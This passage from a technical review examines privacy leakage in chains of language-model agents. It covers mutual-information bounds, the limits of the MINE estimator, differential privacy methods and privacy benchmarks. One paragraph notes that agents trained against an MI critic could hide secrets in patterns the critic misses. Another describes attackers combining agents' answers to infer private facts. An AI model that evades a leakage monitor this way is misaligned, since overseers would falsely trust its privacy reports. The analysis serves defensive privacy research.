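### Why the leaks only add up

A much smaller bound follows from the same assumptions, as long as each agent's task inputs are independent of the secrets and of everything earlier in the chain. Let G_i be what message O_i reveals about the first i secrets together. The chain rule splits it in two:

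G_i = I(O_i; S_i) + I(O_i; S_1,…,S_{i−1} | S_i).

The first term is at most c_i. For the second, once S_i is known, O_i depends on the earlier secrets only through O_{i−1}. By the data-processing inequality, the second term is therefore at most I(O_{i−1}; S_1,…,S_{i−1} | S_i). Since S_i is independent of everything that came before it, this equals G_{i−1}. So

G_i ≤ c_i + G_{i−1},

and the global leakage is at most c_1 + … + c_N. For five agents this is 5c instead of 31c. The sum holds even when the secrets are correlated, because knowing S_i can then only reduce what the earlier message adds about the other secrets.

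The factor of two in the published bound comes from counting the same information twice. Suppose two agents each hold a random bit. The first passes on its bit, and the second reports whether the two bits match. The first agent's local leakage is one bit and the second's is zero, so the published bound allows two bits of total leakage, although the final output is a single bit. The proof counts one bit for what the first message reveals about the first secret, and another for what the second message reveals about the second secret to someone who knows the first secret. The employer sees only the final message, so the two counts cannot both apply. Keeping a negative term that the proof drops would remove the double counting.

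No smaller bound is possible in general. If five agents each add an ε = 1 randomised response about their own bit to the message, the final output leaks exactly 5 × 0.111 = 0.555 nats. The published bound allows 3.44 nats, almost all of the 3.47 nats of entropy in the five bits.

The exponential growth therefore comes from the proof, not from such chains themselves. Early agents do not dominate the total leakage either, since information about the first agent's secret can only be lost as it passes through later agents. A longer chain still needs stricter limits on each agent. To keep the total within 0.1 nats, five agents could each leak 0.02 nats, whereas the published bound would allow only 0.0032 each.

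### Shared inputs and intercepted messages

Both bounds can fail when agents share a task input, which is common because several agents may read the same request. Suppose two agents both receive a random key. The first uses the key to scramble its secret, and the second uses it to unscramble the message. The scrambled message is independent of the secret, so both local leakages are zero, but the final output is the secret. The plain sum becomes valid again if the designer measures each agent's leakage to someone who knows the shared input, in which case the first agent in this example leaks its whole secret.

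DP avoids this problem because it must hold for every value of the task inputs, and the scrambling agent doesn't meet that requirement. If an agent's message satisfies DP for the agent's secret regardless of what else the agent receives, then the final output does too, by post-processing.

An observer who sees messages inside the chain can also learn more than the sum of the local leakages, for instance if one message is a key and another is a secret scrambled with it, as in Cuff and Yu's example. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies a related risk, in which an attacker questions several agents and combines their individually harmless answers. In its tests, no single agent has enough information to reveal the sensitive fact. Having each agent reason about what an attacker might infer reduced the leakage but made the agents less useful for ordinary requests. Letting the agents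 consult one another before answering balanced privacy and usefulness better.

### Training agents to leak less

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri train the agents to minimise

task loss + Σ_i β_i · I(O_i; S_i),

where the weight β_i sets how strongly training penalises agent i's local leakage. They tested this on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, among other benchmarks. The secrets in this test were not patients' details. They included numerical representations of private prompts and indicators of each agent's internal policies.

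The table gives the results for agents based on LLaMA-7B, an open-weight language model. A disclosure counts as blocked if an attacker fails to infer the secret from an agent's message.

| Agents | Penalty | Average estimated MI | Disclosures blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 0.49 | 42% | 95% |
| 2 | yes | 0.06 | 81% | 89% |
| 5 | no | 1.05 | 21% | 87% |
| 5 | yes | 0.14 | 70% | 81% |

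The penalty blocked far more disclosures but lowered task success by six percentage points. These results do not support the exponential bound, although Asif and Mohammadi Amiri say the results match its trend. The bound takes the local leakages as fixed and limits what the final output reveals. The MI column shows the average local leakage, and even that rose steadily with chain length, by 0.15 to 0.21 for each agent added.

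Average mutual information (MI) rose from 0.70 with three agents to 0.90 with four, which is surprising because the fourth agent's job was to rewrite messages so that they leaked less. If the first three agents leaked as much as before, the MI for the fourth agent's own secret must have been about 1.5.

In another test, they penalised only the early agents and kept the total penalty the same. This left substantially more leakage than penalising every agent. They attribute the difference to amplification later in the chain, but the plain sum explains it more simply, because the later agents have their own secrets and were not penalised for leaking them.

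The penalty also helped on PrivacyLens, a benchmark that checks whether an agent's final action reveals information it should withhold. With two agents based on Qwen-2B, leaks fell from 61% to 25% of cases, while task success fell from 90% to 86%. The reported gain in overall success, from 0.12 to 0.65, is too large. The paper defines this score as task success multiplied by the share of disclosures blocked, which gives 0.90 × 0.39 = 0.35 without the penalty, so the score slightly less than doubled.

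### What a low reading can prove

Nobody can calculate MI exactly for the messages that language models exchange, so Asif and Mohammadi Amiri estimate it with a method called MINE. It uses the fact that I(O; S) is the largest value, over all scoring functions T, of

E[T(o,s)] − ln E′[e^(T(o,s))].

Here E is the average over real pairs of message and secret, and E′ is the average after shuffling the secrets among the messages. A small neural network, called a critic, learns a scoring function that maximizes this value. The better the critic distinguishes real pairs from shuffled ones, the higher the estimate.

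With exact averages, any critic gives a value no higher than the true MI. A reading of 0.06 may therefore mean that the agents leak little or that the critic misses most of what they leak. Training makes the second explanation more likely, because the agents learn to lower the critic's reading. They could do so by hiding the secret in a pattern that the two-layer critic cannot recognise. Cundy and Ermon's discriminator missed leakage in the same way.

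Real estimates also rely on samples, and each training batch here had only 16. The second average can depend on rare pairs with very high scores. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that if such a pair has probability 1/N, a sample of N pairs will miss it at least a quarter of the time. The estimate can then be too high. In practice, a MINE estimate is not a reliable lower or upper bound.

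With N samples, an estimator of this type cannot give a high-confidence lower bound above ln N, which is 2.77 nats for 16 samples. McAllester and Stratos prove a similar limit, 2·ln N + 5, for every method that makes no assumptions about the data. They also found an error in the original MINE paper's proof that a moderate number of samples is enough. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) likewise concludes that the sample size must grow exponentially with the MI. If an agent copied out a random 20-bit secret, it would leak 13.9 nats, and this kind of estimator would need about a million samples to confirm the full leak.

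Those limits apply to proving that a leak is large, but a privacy guarantee requires proof that it is small. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also trained a separate attacker on the agents' messages, and its accuracy fell close to chance under the strongest penalties. This is better evidence than the critic's estimate, but a more capable attacker might still succeed.

A designer can get a true upper bound on leakage by restricting the messages. If the agent that reads the medical record may pass on only one of four codes, such as "fit now" or "fit in a month", its message cannot leak more than ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

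### What differential privacy covers

DP also gives guarantees that do not depend on a critic, but each way of applying it to language models protects only part of what an agent handles.

| Where DP applies | Protected unit | What stays exposed at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One training sequence | Everything the agent reads while working |
| Examples in the prompt | One example | The request and any other records in the prompt |
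| Replies about a database | One record | The request, and facts that many records share |
| Noised text | A whole document, or marked words in it | Any sensitive words left unmarked, if only marked words are covered |

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) is a language model with a billion parameters, trained under DP from the start. The training algorithm limits the influence of each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) and adds Gaussian noise. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence. The team tested the model by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately.

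A document can have weaker protection than a sequence, because the training data may include it up to seven times. If the copies fall in seven different sequences, the group rule gives ε = 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Private training also made the model less capable. It answered 11% of trivia test questions correctly, against 40% for a non-private model of the same size, and performed about as well overall as models from about five years earlier. If the clinic used VaultGemma to answer the employer, DP training would not stop the model from copying the employee's medical record into its answer, because the model reads the record only at run time.

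A clinic might instead put solved cases into the prompt as examples. DP can then hide whether a particular case was among them. One approach takes a noisy vote among predictions from separate groups of cases. In *Private PoEtry*, Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026) combine the predictions differently and report accuracy more than 30 percentage points higher on average than earlier DP methods.

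These methods do not necessarily suit a long-running agent. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) assumes that each client asks only one question. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that when methods protect each token, privacy loss grows with the length of the text, and a single image can take up hundreds of tokens. Its method instead adds noise to the model's internal activations, so the privacy loss does not depend on the number of tokens.

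Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, apply DP to an agent's replies about a database. A language model gives each possible next token a score and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. If changing one record changes no score by more than Δ, each token satisfies DP with ε = 2Δ/T, and a reply of L tokens satisfies it with

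ε = 2ΔL/T.

With Δ = 0.1, T = 1 and a reply of 100 tokens, ε is 20. Lowering ε to 1 would require a temperature of 20. A token that the model would normally choose 22,000 times as often as another would then be only 1.65 times as likely, so the reply would be close to random text. Using the formula also requires knowing Δ, and a single record can change a model's scores a great deal. In a small test with GPT-2, the measured privacy loss generally fell as the temperature rose, but the test compared only one pair of databases. Yang and Zhu leave chains of agents to future work.

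Adding noise to whole documents runs into the same difficulty. In *DP-Fusion*, Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025) tested methods that paraphrase court cases while hiding names, dates and case codes. Their attacker picked the hidden words from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. An earlier method, DP-Prompt, limits the range of the scores and covers the whole document. At a setting that gave readable text, ε was above 100,000 and the attacker succeeded about half the time. Narrowing the range enough to bring ε down to about 5,000 produced garbled text.

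DP-Fusion protects only words marked as sensitive. It runs the model with and without those words and blends the resulting next-token probabilities, keeping the blend close to the probabilities computed without them. The protected unit is all the marked words of one type, such as every name. For paraphrases of up to 900 tokens, ε ranged from 16 to 66, and the text was much better than DP-Prompt's.

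Even ε = 16 allows the odds to change by a factor of almost nine million, so the formal guarantee is weak. In tests, though, the best attack succeeded only 27% to 29% of the time, compared with 63% against an ordinary paraphrase. Deleting the marked words before paraphrasing also lowered the rate to 29%, so most of the protection probably comes from staying close to the redacted version. Neither method protects words that the marking step misses, which came to 3.9% with an off-the-shelf tool.

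An agent's session may combine several of these protections with access controls and stored memory. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) write in *Agents That Know Too Much* that no existing framework turns the separate protections into one guarantee for the whole session. They call this the most important technical gap in the field.

### Who should learn what

The clinic's agents might share a diagnosis with the employee's doctor but should not share it with her employer. *Rethinking Privacy in RL for Sequential Decision-making in the Age of LLMs* (Fan, Wattenhofer and colleagues, 2025) argues that traditional privacy frameworks, including DP and MI constraints, fail to handle such differences in context. It says they also miss patterns over time, strategies revealed by a policy, and information spread across several parties.

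They are right that neither measure can determine whether a disclosure is appropriate. Their other objections are less convincing, because a designer can often address them by choosing a different protected unit, secret or observer. For example, user-level DP covers patterns across a person's whole history, and an MI constraint can cover a policy's actions.

Fan and colleagues propose replacement definitions that mostly reuse the measures they criticise. One applies the DP inequality to stretches of behaviour of different lengths, another limits a Rényi divergence between policies' behaviour, and a third limits conditional MI. Their definition for context requires a system to meet each context's privacy requirement with high probability, but it takes those requirements as given, so someone still has to decide that the doctor may see the diagnosis and the employer may not.

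They also state that limiting how much a policy depends on private data reduces its reward in every finite decision problem. This is false when the same policy is best regardless of what the private data contain, as with the virtual assistant that bought a VPN.

Once someone has set the rules, DP can help express them. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) connects DP with access control at run time. For instance, the clinic could require DP for the medical record when the employer asks and drop the requirement when the doctor asks.

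Contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, offers a way to set such rules. It judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. Lahjouji and Colaco list several tests of whether language models follow norms of this kind:

- ConfAIde tests what a model discloses in conversation, and PrivacyLens tests an agent's actions.
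- PrivaCI-Bench also checks compliance with privacy law.
- AgentDAM tests whether web agents use only the personal data that a task needs.
- MAGPIE tests agents that must use private data to work together, and AgentLeak examines the messages between agents.

These tests can catch an obvious breach that an average MI figure would hide, but passing them does not guarantee privacy in situations they don't cover. The tests may also miss an agent that never mentions a diagnosis but reveals it through a pattern of appointments. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that follows an agent across databases, tools, memory and messages under a single privacy policy. They also cite a warning that researchers often apply contextual integrity in ways that depart from the theory.

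The PrivacyLens experiment by Asif and Mohammadi Amiri shows how an MI penalty can conflict with such norms. They penalised leakage about secrets that included the recipient of the information and the terms on which it is shared, which an agent needs to know to decide what to share. If the doctor and the employer are equally likely to ask, an agent that tells only the doctor reveals through its action who asked, leaking 0.693 nats. An agent with zero leakage about the recipient would have to treat both requests the same way.
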